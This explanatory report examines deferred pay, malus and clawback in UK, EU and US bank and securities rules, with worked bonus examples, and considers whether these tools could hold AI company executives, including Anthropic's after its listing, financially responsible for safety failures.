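# Deferred Pay, Malus and Clawback for AI Executives

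## What deferred pay, malus and clawback are

Deferred pay, malus and clawback keep an employee's pay at risk after the work that earned it is finished. They apply to variable pay, which means bonuses and share awards whose amount or value can change, and not to fixed salary. Deferral means awarding variable pay now but giving the employee ownership of it only over later years. Malus means reducing or cancelling an award before the employee owns it, and clawback means recovering pay afterwards. In this report, "forfeiture" means losing pay through either malus or clawback.

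Banks use these tools the most because regulators pushed for them after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies listed in the US have a separate, narrower duty to recover some executive pay after a restatement, which is a correction of financial statements they have already published. AI developers also give their senior people much of their pay in awards whose value can change, so the same tools could in principle make a serious safety failure costly to the people responsible for it.

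### One award, from grant to sale

Suppose a bank executive earns a £1 million bonus for 2026. In March 2027 the bank formally promises her the award, a step called the grant. It pays £400,000 in cash immediately and defers the other £600,000, which it promises in shares. A third of the shares vest, or become hers, each March from 2028 to 2030. She must then keep each batch for a one-year holding period, so she can sell the first shares in March 2029 and the last in March 2031.

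Suppose that in 2026 she approved lending that broke the bank's risk limits. The bank's options for her 2026 bonus depend mostly on when someone finds out. If that happens in November 2026, before the bonus has been granted, the bank can set a smaller one, which is called an in-year adjustment. After granting the bonus, the bank can apply malus to any part that has not vested and can use only clawback for the rest.

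| When the failure comes to light | In-year adjustment | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | up to £1,000,000 | – | – |
| Mid-2027 | – | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| Mid-2028 | – | £400,000 | £600,000 |
| Mid-2029 | – | £200,000 | £800,000 |
| Mid-2030 | – | – | £1,000,000 |

These figures exclude changes in the share price and her bonus for the year of discovery, which the bank could also cut if she still works there. Shares in the holding period count as clawback because she already owns them, though she cannot yet sell them.

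The definitions follow *Legal And Regulatory Challenges to the Use of Compensation Tools* (2024) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities. Older documents use the words differently. In 2009, officials used "clawback" to mean cancelling pay that the bank still held, which is now called malus.

Forfeiture requires a trigger, a defined event that permits or compels it. Fraud and breaches of risk policy are the easiest triggers to use because they are already grounds for dismissal in most countries. Poor results are harder to use because an executive can fairly argue that profit falls for many reasons outside her control. The Financial Stability Board reports that both firms and supervisors struggle to specify exactly which circumstances should trigger malus.

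### Why malus is easier to carry out than clawback

Under malus the bank still has the money and declines to pay what it promised, so an executive who objects has to start the dispute herself. Under clawback the bank must get money back from someone who may have spent it, paid tax on it and left for a competitor.

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its member jurisdictions in April and May 2024 and found much the same order of difficulty. Three jurisdictions reported great difficulty with malus, and clawback was the hardest tool to use. In some countries, labour law gives employers no right to reclaim pay. Elsewhere, a bank may need a legal opinion or a court decision on how much the employee owes, how she should repay it and what happens to the tax. The bank must also show, years later, what she did wrong and how much of the damage she caused. The published cases took several years.

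Pay and personnel executives from large financial firms told the Board at a workshop that July that clawback is overrated because firms can so rarely apply it, though one participant said their own firm had won clawback and malus cases in court. The executives are not neutral, since their firms are subject to these rules. But their complaint is consistent with the Financial Stability Board's *Effective Implementation of FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and Implementation Standards* (2021), which had already reported that firms commonly used in-year adjustments and malus, but that clawback was not widespread.

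The length of deferral matters a good deal, because each extra year before vesting is another year in which the company can use malus instead of clawback. But a longer deferral doesn't make a board willing to cut pay. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, the board's pay committee knew of weaknesses in risk management but chose not to cut variable pay because it feared that senior executives would leave.

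### Paid now, harmed later

Deferred pay, malus and clawback address a timing problem, in which someone can be paid this year for a decision that harms other people much later. *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), written by the Board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, illustrates this with two bank employees who generate the same short-run profit. One is a trader who ends each day holding no positions, so the bank can lose money only during trading hours. The other arranges long-term loans or similar assets, which bring in large fees at the start but can go bad at any time over their life. A bonus based on the year's profit rewards both employees equally. If the second employee's assets fail in year six, he will already have his bonus, and that year's shareholders will take the loss.

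Many banks paid people in shares before 2008, so that they would lose when the company lost, but this remedy was not enough.

One reason is limited liability. A shareholder can lose the value of her shares but nothing beyond it. If a bank has assets worth A and debts of D, its shares are worth A − D when that figure is positive and zero otherwise:

value of shares = max(A − D, 0)

Suppose a company's assets are worth 100 and its debts are 90, so its shares are worth 10. Managers can leave things as they are, or take a gamble that turns the assets into 115 or 80 with equal probability. The gamble lowers the average value of the assets to 97.5. But the shares end up worth either 25 or nothing, an average of 12.5, so a shareholder who looks only at averages prefers to gamble. The lenders bear the loss, because half the time they recover only 80 of the 90 they are owed. In a bank, some of those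 lenders are depositors backed by a public insurer.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, set out this argument but doubt that it settles much. A chief executive with most of her wealth in one company might well turn down the gamble, even if it looks good on average, because she cannot bear the bad outcome. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means the effect of share ownership depends on how much of her wealth is still tied up in the company when she decides.

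The other weakness is that people can sell their shares, which ordinary vesting does little to prevent. The Financial Stability Forum pointed out that employees usually forfeit unvested shares only if they leave, so anyone who stays collects them however earlier decisions turn out. Even those who leave may lose nothing if their new employer compensates them. The Forum added that most staff below the top level think their own actions barely affect the company's fortunes. A share award therefore gives them little reason to be careful.

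### What Bear Stearns and Lehman executives took out

The 2008 crisis was the best-known test of these arguments. Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September. Newspapers reported that the banks' executives had lost their wealth along with their firms, and their losses on paper were enormous. The shares held by Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million in value from their peak in early 2007. His counterpart at Bear Stearns received $61 million for shares that had once been worth $963 million.

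In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) used the banks' filings with the US securities regulator to add up what the top five executives at each bank had already taken out from 2000 onward, excluding salaries.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (millions of 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
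| Value of holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Total less starting value | 664 | 413 |

Even after subtracting everything they owned at the start, both groups gained hundreds of millions of dollars, while investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. Bear Stearns paid these executives no bonuses for 2007, which was effectively an in-year adjustment. Neither bank's pay arrangements required executives to return bonuses from earlier years, and neither bank recovered any.

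Both banks generally made executives wait five years before selling an award of shares, longer than many later rules would require. The wait made less difference than one might expect. It delayed the first sale, but these executives had long careers at the same firm, so another five-year-old award became available to sell each year, and each year they sold. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise early if the share price rose past set levels, which it usually did within about a year. From 2000 to 2007, the executives with complete records sold 8.1 million shares at Bear Stearns and 23.5 million at Lehman, more in each case than the same people still held in 2008.

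Bebchuk and colleagues claim only that the pay arrangements gave the executives a reason to accept too much risk of a large loss at some unknown date. Executives who had foreseen the collapse would have sold everything in 2007, and these executives did not. It is impossible to tell from the figures whether the pay arrangements influenced anyone's decisions, because overconfidence would have produced the same ones.

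Fahlenbrach and Stulz disagree with Bebchuk and colleagues, concluding that poor alignment between chief executives and shareholders cannot explain what happened in the crisis. They studied 95 US banks with complete pay data, while Bebchuk and colleagues studied two that collapsed. At the end of 2006 the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's total pay. More than three-quarters reported no sales of their own bank's shares over the next two years, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged against a fall. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares and the median one $5.1 million. If anything, banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more money tied to the share price. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower.

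The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start counting losses at the end of 2006, so for a chief executive who had been selling shares since 2000, they count only the losses on the shares he had left. Their evidence that nobody saw the crash coming is strong, and it counts against the idea that executives knowingly cashed in before it. But their test is about alignment with shareholders. If shareholders gain from risks that lenders and the public partly bear, aligning executives with shareholders doesn't protect against those risks, and the poor results of the best-aligned banks are roughly what one would expect. This is a reason to make pay depend on how risks turn out, whatever the executive believed at the time.

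### The 2009 principles

Governments acted before economists had settled any of this. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum issued nine principles for large financial firms. Under these principles, boards should take charge of pay systems, pay should reflect risk and how risks turn out, and supervisors should step in where firms fall short. Deferral stems from the sixth principle, that firms should not finalise payments over short periods when the risks run over long ones. That September the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) added numbers. Firms should defer 40 to 60 percent of variable pay for senior executives and other staff who materially affect the firm's risk, and more than 60 percent for the most senior, over at least three years. More than half of variable pay should come in shares or similar instruments,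 and staff should promise not to hedge away the risk. G20 leaders endorsed both documents that year, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic review on compensation* (2010). The Board cannot bind anyone, so these standards are binding only through national rules, several of which now set longer deferral periods.

### The question for AI companies

AI companies have a similar problem. Their senior staff receive large equity awards, often as restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once the holder meets stated conditions, usually continued service. Before a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can sell shares to investors or the company through an organised sale called a tender offer. An executive could approve a model's release one year and sell much of her stake the next, before a dangerous flaw came to light. Malus could then cancel only her unvested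 equity, and service-based vesting alone would cancel nothing while she stayed. The problem can also be harder for AI companies than for banks, because a bad loan eventually appears in the bank's own accounts, whereas harm from an AI system may fall on outsiders and barely affect the share price. In that case, a forfeiture scheme would need a trigger other than financial loss, and enough equity still unvested when the harm appears.

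## How bank pay rules in the UK and EU keep bonuses at risk

Two regulators oversee bankers' pay in the UK. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and markets. Since October 2025 the FCA has mostly referred banks to the PRA's rules instead of keeping its own set. The binding rules are in the *Remuneration* part of the PRA's rulebook. A supervisory statement, also titled *Remuneration* (2025), sets out how the PRA expects banks to apply them.

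The rules cover banks, building societies and the investment firms that the PRA supervises, including UK branches of foreign firms. Small firms need not defer pay or apply malus and clawback. A firm is small if its assets average no more than £4 billion, or up to £20 billion if it does little trading and meets several other conditions. The rules are minimums for all other firms.

### Who counts as a material risk taker

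A bank must start by identifying its material risk takers. Board members, senior managers, and the heads of major business units and control functions (risk management, compliance and internal audit) always qualify. The list also includes the heads of legal affairs, finance, human resources, information technology and information security.

The rules cover some employees because of the decisions they can make. These include anyone who can approve or veto a single loan worth at least 0.5 percent of the bank's core capital and at least £4.5 million, with similar thresholds for trading. They also include anyone who can approve or veto a new product, whether alone or as a voting member of a committee. Approving a new product is the closest banking equivalent to approving the release of an AI model.

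Until October 2025, high pay alone was enough to bring someone under the rules. A bank had to include anyone earning £660,000 or more and, if it had over 1,000 employees, the best-paid 0.3 percent. PRA (2025), the legal instrument behind that month's reform, deleted both tests. A bank now only has to consider whether its best-paid 0.3 percent affect its risk. It can leave someone out without asking the regulator, but must record why.

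A material risk taker is exempt from most of the rules below if her total pay is no more than £660,000 and variable pay is no more than 33 percent of it. Someone earning £650,000, including a £200,000 bonus, can therefore receive the whole bonus immediately. Before the reform, the exemption applied only to variable pay of up to £44,000. The bank must still be able to claw back her bonus for at least a year, or five years for any part it chooses to defer.

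### How much the bank holds back

A bank must defer at least 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and at least 60 percent of anything above that. For a bonus of B pounds, the minimum is:

deferred amount = 0.4 × min(B, 660,000) + 0.6 × max(B − 660,000, 0)

Deferral lasts at least four years. The deferred amount can vest no faster than in equal yearly instalments, so at most a quarter vests on each anniversary.

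At least half of the whole bonus must come in shares or similar instruments. Where possible, the bank should include some debt that it can write down or convert into shares if it gets into trouble. This debt partly solves the limited-liability problem, because it makes the employee a lender to the bank as well as a shareholder. She must keep any shares paid upfront for at least a year, but she can sell deferred shares as soon as they vest.

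Staff must promise not to escape the risk to their pay by hedging it or insuring against it. The PRA's ban on hedging covers deals in which a third party compensates an employee for any reduction in pay.

A banker could also avoid the risk to her deferred bonus by changing jobs, if her new employer makes up for the pay she gives up by leaving. UK rules have covered these payments, known as buy-outs, since 2017. A buy-out should vest no faster than the award it replaces. Her old bank still decides whether she should lose any of it, and the new bank has to carry out that decision.

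### How long clawback lasts

Clawback applies for at least seven years from the date of the award, even after the employee leaves. It covers both the part of the bonus that the bank paid immediately and the deferred part.

For people in the most senior regulated roles, which the PRA calls senior management functions, the bank can extend this period to at least ten years. These roles include chief executive, chief financial officer and chief risk officer. The bank can do this if it has opened an investigation that might lead to clawback, or if a regulator, including a foreign one, has told the bank that it has opened one. The bank must notify the employee before the original seven years end. Without the extension, a senior manager could keep her money simply because an investigation was slow. The law firm CMS (2015) reported that the regulators introduced the ten-year limit for performance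 years starting in or after January 2016.

Slow investigations also limit malus, because a bank can't apply it to an instalment that has already vested. The PRA therefore expects banks to freeze all unvested awards of anyone under investigation until the bank has made a decision and told that person.

### What triggers malus and clawback

Some triggers depend on what the employee did, while others depend only on what happened to the bank or her part of it.

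| Trigger | Malus | Clawback | Does it need personal fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error by the employee | Yes | Yes | Yes, though an honest mistake can be enough |
| The employee took part in, or was responsible for, conduct that caused the bank significant losses | Yes | Yes | Involvement or responsibility |
| The employee fell short of appropriate standards of fitness and propriety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
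| The bank or business unit suffers a material failure of risk management | Yes | Yes | No, but clawback depends partly on her role |
| The bank or business unit suffers a material downturn in financial performance | Yes | No | No |

After a material failure of risk management, the PRA expects the bank to consider cutting the pay of anyone who knew about the failure, or should have known, and did too little about it. The bank should also consider cutting the pay of senior people who were indirectly responsible, including those who set its culture and strategy. It does not have to prove that a particular employee broke a rule. When deciding on clawback, the bank must take into account how close the employee was to the failure and how much responsibility she held.

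This trigger can apply even if the bank loses no money, which makes it the most useful part of the regime for AI companies. But it depends on a recognisable standard of risk management against which to judge a failure, and banks have had decades of supervision in which to develop one.

The duty to use clawback is worded more strongly than the duty to use malus, although malus is much easier to carry out. If a clawback trigger occurs, the bank must make all reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount. If a malus trigger occurs, the bank "should" reduce the unvested award. Failing to do so is not itself a breach, but it can count as evidence that the bank broke a broader rule that variable pay may vest only if the bank can afford it and performance justifies it.

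The rules set no fixed penalty. The bank decides how much of the bonus to take, and should consider fines, financial losses, compensation owed to customers and damage to its reputation, as well as harm that doesn't appear in its accounts, such as disruption to services. The employee must have a chance to respond.

In practice, banks have often left senior managers' pay untouched. A law firm's note on the reform, A&O Shearman's *UK regulatory reform emphasising individual accountability through remuneration*, cites the PRA's estimate that in 80 percent of the risk events where a bank applied malus to some employees, it adjusted no senior manager's pay. Some of those events may have been too minor to involve senior managers, but that seems unlikely to explain most of them.

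Since October 2025, a bank must set criteria for when a person's role or seniority makes it reasonable to hold them responsible. When those criteria are met, the bank must consider cutting the person's pay, but it does not have to do so. Three respondents to the regulators' consultation complained that "reasonable" was too vague. The PRA declined to define it further because it wanted banks to keep their discretion.

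### Why risk and compliance staff have separate pay

A bank's control staff are often best placed to stop or report a bad decision. Suppose a risk officer's bonus is 1 percent of the profit of the trading desk she oversees. If she blocks a trade that the desk expects to earn £10 million, she gives up £100,000, but if she approves it and it loses money, most of the loss falls on other people.

To avoid a conflict of interest, a bank must base control staff's pay on the objectives of their own function, independently of how well the business they oversee performs. It must pay them enough to attract good people, and the PRA thinks variable pay should usually make up a smaller share of their pay than it does for staff in that business. The board's pay committee directly oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers, which makes it harder for an executive to punish an officer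 who challenges him.

Business managers can comment on a control officer's work, but the bank must guard against undue influence, especially when the officer sits within their team. Risk and compliance staff should have significant input into a colleague's bonus when they have concerns about that colleague's behaviour or risk-taking.

They are not fully independent, however. A chief risk officer is also a material risk taker, so at least half of a large bonus will come in the bank's shares or similar instruments. Her pay may not depend on any one desk, but it still rises with the success of the whole bank, whose risks she oversees. Staff who test AI models for dangerous behaviour would face the same conflict if most of their pay were in company shares.

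### The October 2025 reform

The UK used to require longer deferral than most other countries. The old periods in this table come from the PRA's earlier rules, *Remuneration Structures*. The proposed and final periods come from *PS21/25* (2025), a policy statement the PRA issued jointly with the FCA.

| Material risk taker | Before the reform | Proposed in November 2024 | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
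| Higher-paid, in a senior management function | 7 years, with no vesting before year 3 | 5 years | 4 years |
| Higher-paid, in another key role | 5 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Most others | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

The Bank of England press release *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the change as a cut from eight years to four. The eighth year comes from the old holding period of six to twelve months on deferred shares, which the reform abolished. The seven-year clawback period for higher-paid staff did not change.

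Other changes let bankers receive more of their bonuses sooner. A bank previously had to defer 60 percent of the entire bonus once it reached £500,000. Someone with a £499,000 bonus could receive £299,400 immediately, but someone with a £500,000 bonus could receive only £200,000. The new formula removes that drop. Banks also no longer have to split both the immediate and deferred parts equally between cash and shares, so they can pay more cash immediately if they defer more shares. They can also pay dividends or interest on deferred awards.

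The rules came into force on 16 October 2025 and apply fully to performance years starting on or after that date. For a bank whose performance year is the calendar year, that means 2026 onwards. Banks could choose to apply the deferral changes sooner, including to past awards that had not yet vested, so an executive who had accepted a seven-year deferral might not have to wait the full seven years.

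#### The case for four years

The regulators relied mainly on an internal analysis of how long problems take to surface. In it, 70 percent of adverse outcomes in recent years came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half did so within three. The regulators therefore rejected a request for a three-year minimum.

The regulators also argued that shorter deferral would make UK banks more competitive employers. Banks had been moving pay from bonuses into salaries, which they cannot cut after a failure, and the regulators hoped to reverse this. The argument is reasonable, since a long deferral protects nobody if it leads a bank to replace the bonus with salary. But banks could instead keep salaries as they are and pay the same bonuses sooner.

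#### The case against

According to the regulators' figures, 30 percent of adverse outcomes take more than four years to emerge. The analysis cannot include problems that nobody has found yet, and a count of outcomes does not show whether the late ones were the most expensive.

Part of the deferred pay vests each year, which weakens the protection of a four-year deferral. For higher-paid senior managers, deferred pay now vests after two and a half years on average, down from five under the old rules. More than a fifth of outcomes emerged between three and four years after the decision, by which time at least half of the deferred pay will normally have vested. However, deferral starts only when the bank makes the award, which may be more than a year after the decision, so the bank has slightly longer than four years in total.

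The regulators accepted that more failures might surface after deferral ends, but they pointed to other safeguards, including clawback, the freeze during investigations, and the power to cut a person's unvested pay from later years. The last two safeguards work only if the person still has unvested pay when the investigation begins.

Hardly anyone made these criticisms during the consultation. The 20 responses strongly supported the proposals overall. Two asked for even shorter deferral, and one of these supplied data from selected firms showing that many problems had emerged within three years. Only one respondent warned that the change should not encourage a risk-taking culture at odds with a firm's long-term health, and it did not oppose shorter periods. ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers’ Remuneration Rules Update* (2025), from a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, describes the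 cut as a shift in regulation towards making London more competitive. Some competitors face even lighter rules, because US regulators have never finished the bank pay rule that Congress ordered in 2010.

### How the EU rules compare

The UK wrote many of its rules to implement Article 94 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, so the two systems have a lot in common. Like a UK bank, an EU bank must defer at least 40 percent of variable pay and provide at least half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments. For very large awards, an EU bank must defer 60 percent of the whole amount, whereas a UK bank can limit the 60 percent rate to the part above £660,000.

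Deferral is now longer in the EU than in the UK. Mercer, a pay consultancy, gives the EU minimum as four to five years, and the five-year minimum applies to directors and senior managers of significant banks. The EU exemption is also much narrower, covering only staff whose variable pay is at most €50,000 a year and at most a third of their total pay. A banker with a £200,000 bonus might therefore avoid deferral in London but not in Frankfurt.

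The UK abolished its bonus cap in 2023, but the EU still has one. Variable pay there cannot exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agree. Even with shareholder approval, an executive would need a salary of at least €500,000 to receive a €1 million bonus. The cap limits how much she can gain from a gamble, but it also encourages banks to pay higher salaries.

EU law is less specific about recovery. Article 94 requires banks to make up to 100 percent of variable pay subject to malus or clawback, within the limits of national contract and labour law. Banks' criteria must cover staff who were responsible for conduct that caused significant losses, and staff who failed to meet standards of fitness and propriety. The UK rules repeat these criteria. But the directive sets no minimum clawback period. The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed guidance for EU banks, asks that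 the period cover at least the deferral period and any holding period that follows. For a senior manager, that is about six years, compared with seven to ten in the UK.

The Authority's guidelines prohibit dividends and interest on deferred shares before vesting and generally require a holding period afterwards. The UK has dropped both requirements. The PRA still expects UK banks to follow the 2015 version of the guidelines where it does not conflict with the PRA's own rules, but it has not adopted the 2021 revision.

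### A £1 million bonus, year by year

Suppose the chief financial officer of a large UK bank earns a £1 million bonus for 2026, which the bank awards in March 2027 on the minimum terms the rules allow. The bank must defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60 percent of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). The deferred total of £468,000 vests in four instalments of £117,000.

The bank can pay the other £532,000 immediately. If it pays the entire deferred part in shares, only £32,000 of the immediate payment must also be in shares to reach the required half, so she can receive £500,000 in cash on the first day. Under the old rules, she could have received at most £200,000 in cash that day.

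The table shows how much of the bonus the bank could cancel or reclaim after each March. The last two columns give the unvested amount under the old UK rules and under the EU minimum for a large award of equal value, with five-year deferral. The figures ignore changes in the share price.

| After March | Paid or vested that month | Malus | Clawback | Malus, old UK rules | Malus, EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
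| 2027 | £532,000 | £468,000 | £532,000 | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| 2028 | £117,000 | £351,000 | £649,000 | £600,000 | £480,000 |
| 2029 | £117,000 | £234,000 | £766,000 | £600,000 | £360,000 |
| 2030 | £117,000 | £117,000 | £883,000 | £480,000 | £240,000 |
| 2031 | £117,000 | – | £1,000,000 | £360,000 | £120,000 |
| 2032 | – | – | £1,000,000 | £240,000 | – |
| 2033 | – | – | £1,000,000 | £120,000 | – |
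| 2034 | – | – | Only if extended | – | – |

In autumn 2029 the bank discovers a material failure of risk management in her area in 2026. It can apply malus to the £234,000 that is still unvested, and should freeze that amount while it investigates because half of it will otherwise vest the following March. To recover more, it would have to claw back some of the £766,000 she already has. Under the old rules, £600,000 would still have been unvested.

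If the failure surfaces in year six, in autumn 2032, the whole bonus has vested and the bank can only use clawback. It must make reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount. It has until March 2034, but if the investigation is still going on, it can notify her before then and extend the period to at least March 2037. Clawback also has narrower triggers than cancellation. If profits collapsed without any error or risk-management failure, the bank could have cancelled £234,000 in 2029 but could not recover anything in 2032.

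The bank's position is better if she still works there and has received a similar bonus every year. In autumn 2032 she would hold £1.17 million of unvested pay from her four most recent awards, and the bank could reduce it for a failure that dates from 2026. Under the old rules she would have held £3 million in unvested pay. If she had retired in 2028, all her awards would have vested by autumn 2032, and the bank would have to ask her to pay the money back.

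## What US clawback law recovers, and what it leaves out

US law makes executives of listed companies return pay only after the company restates its accounts, under two provisions. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which dates from 2002, applies only if there was misconduct. Rule 10D-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022, also covers honest mistakes. US law puts no general duty on companies to cancel or reclaim pay after a failure of risk management, whereas a UK bank may have to do so even if its accounts were accurate.

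### Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Act after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 304 applies when misconduct leads a company to break a financial reporting requirement so seriously that it must restate its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. They must also give the company any profit they made from selling its securities during that period.

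Suppose a company publishes its accounts on 1 March 2027 and later restates them because a sales manager invented orders. In the 12 months after publication, the chief executive receives a $1 million bonus and $4 million of shares from RSUs, and makes a $2 million profit by selling older shares. She could owe the company all $7 million, even if the invented orders barely affected her bonus.

The Act does not specify whose misconduct counts, and executives argued that it had to be their own. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). The SEC had sued the former chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, a California water-treatment company that had restated its accounts, and the trial judge had ruled for both men. The appeals court held that the SEC can seek repayment from officers who did nothing wrong themselves, because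 the Act refers to the company's failure to comply and to misconduct in general. It sent the case back to the lower court.

Only the SEC can enforce section 304. The same appeals court decided in 2008 that shareholders cannot sue under it. The SEC can also exempt anyone it chooses. The SEC waited until 2009 to use the section against an executive it did not accuse of wrongdoing, the former chief executive of CSK Auto, a car-parts retailer. It sought more than $4 million from him and settled for $2.8 million.

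### How Rule 10D-1 works

Congress ordered a broader rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. The SEC first proposed one in 2015 and reopened it for comment in 2021 and 2022, according to Nixon Peabody's *FAQs SEC's new incentive compensation clawback and disclosure rules* (2022). Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks* reports that the commissioners adopted it by a 3–2 vote and that the dissenters thought it was too broad and too prescriptive.

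The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, the release that adopted the rule, directs stock exchanges to set listing standards on recovering pay. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did so in almost the same words as the SEC. Their standards took effect on 2 October 2023, and companies had until 1 December to adopt a written policy, as Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted* explains. An exchange can delist a company that fails to adopt a policy or follow it.

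Recovery starts when a company concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that it must restate its accounts. The rule also covers smaller corrections, known as "little r" restatements, which fix errors that were not material to the earlier accounts but would distort the current year's if the company left them alone or corrected them all at once. SEC staff estimated that these may be roughly three times as common as full restatements, so including them greatly widened the rule.

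The company must then identify its current and former executive officers. The term covers the president, the finance and accounting chiefs, the heads of major business units and functions, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. It probably includes an AI company's head of research but not a senior researcher who leads the testing of a new model, although a UK bank might treat someone with similar influence as a material risk taker.

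The rule covers pay that these officers received in the three completed financial years before the company reached its conclusion. An officer receives pay, for this purpose, in the year when the company meets the performance measure, even if the money arrives later. She must return the difference between what she received and what she would have received on the corrected figures:

amount to return = pay received − pay due on the restated figures

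The company calculates this before tax, so she owes the full difference even if she has already paid tax on it. If her pay depended on the share price, the company must reasonably estimate how much the error affected the price.

The rule applies whether or not the executive was at fault, which Mayer Brown (2022) calls recovery on a "no-fault" basis. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, defended this on the grounds that the officers were never entitled to the money. Because the rule corrects an overpayment and adds no penalty, an executive who inflates profits to increase her bonus risks losing only the increase under it, though section 304 and fraud law can cost her far more.

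PwC's *Exchange Act Rule* reproduces the ban on companies indemnifying executives for recovered pay. The SEC also prohibits companies from paying for insurance against recovery. Executives can buy that insurance with their own money, whereas UK bankers must promise not to insure against losing their deferred bonuses.

A company can choose not to recover pay for only three reasons. It may find, after a reasonable attempt, that outside costs such as legal fees would exceed the amount it could recover. Recovery may break a law of the company's home country that predates the rule, or it may cause a retirement plan to lose its tax status. The independent directors who oversee pay must decide that one of these reasons applies. They cannot excuse an executive because she behaved well or because the company wants to keep her.

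#### A worked recovery

Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 1 percent of operating profit. In May 2029 her company concludes that it must restate four years of accounts because it recorded some revenue too early. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Financial year | Reported profit | Restated profit | Bonus received | Bonus due | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200 | 180 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
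| 2026 | 220 | 180 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 2027 | 250 | 190 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 2028 | 260 | 230 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The company must recover $1.3 million, the excess for 2026 to 2028. She keeps the extra $200,000 from 2025 because that year falls outside the three-year period. The amount recovered also depends on how the bonus is designed. If the company had instead promised her a flat $2 million for reaching a profit of $240 million in 2027, she would have to return the whole payment for that year because the restated profit is below the target.

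### Why shares that vest with time escape the rule

Rule 10D-1 covers only incentive pay, which it defines as pay granted, earned or vested at least partly because the company met a financial reporting measure. These measures include revenue, profit and any other figure derived from the accounts, as well as share price and total shareholder return. The definition excludes salary, bonuses for opening a certain number of stores or completing a merger, and equity that vests only because the holder stays or because of a non-financial event.

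Suppose the chief executive in the example also received $10 million of shares between 2026 and 2028 from RSUs that vested as long as she stayed employed. The inflated profits pushed up the share price, and she sold the shares before the restatement. She may have gained more from the error through these shares than through her bonus, but Rule 10D-1 does not require her to return any of that gain. If the same shares had vested when the share price reached a set level, the rule would have covered them.

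Anthropic is a useful test because it has just become subject to the rule. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit, citing the registration statement Anthropic filed with the SEC before selling shares to the public, reports that the company's RSUs carry two conditions. Holders must complete a period of service, four years for most awards, and the registration statement must take effect.

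The same two conditions apply to the company's top executives. Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei each received RSUs in 2025 that were worth about $30 million at the end of that year. These vest in stages from February 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The chief financial officer's 2026 award also depends on continued employment and the registration statement, according to a separate Financial Express article on him.

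Rule 10D-1 does not cover these awards, because neither condition is a financial reporting measure. NDTV Profit uses the accounting term "performance condition" for the second, but it requires no particular level of revenue, profit or share price. An error in the registration statement's financial statements would not bring the awards under the rule, because they depend on the document taking effect and not on any figure in it. Anthropic could not have sold shares to the public until the registration statement took effect, so holders now need only complete their service.

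Section 304 fills part of the gap by covering equity pay of any kind and profits from share sales. It could apply to Anthropic's chief executive and chief financial officer if misconduct led to a restatement, but not to the president or the heads of research and safety. The table shows how the two provisions would apply to executives at any listed AI company.

| What happened | Cash bonus based on revenue | RSUs that vested with service |
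|---|---|---|
| An honest accounting error | Executive officers return the excess | No recovery |
| Accounting misconduct | Executive officers return the excess; the chief executive and chief financial officer may owe 12 months of bonuses in full | The chief executive and chief financial officer may owe 12 months of equity pay |
| The release of a dangerous model, with accurate accounts | No recovery | No recovery |

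A safety failure could cost the company billions of dollars without causing a restatement, because the company would normally record the loss in the year it arose and its earlier accounts would remain correct. A restatement would follow only if those accounts had been wrong on the facts available at the time, for example if they left out compensation the company already knew it would probably owe victims. A false public claim about a model's safety would trigger neither provision unless it also made the accounts wrong.

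### What the SEC proposed in 2025 and 2026

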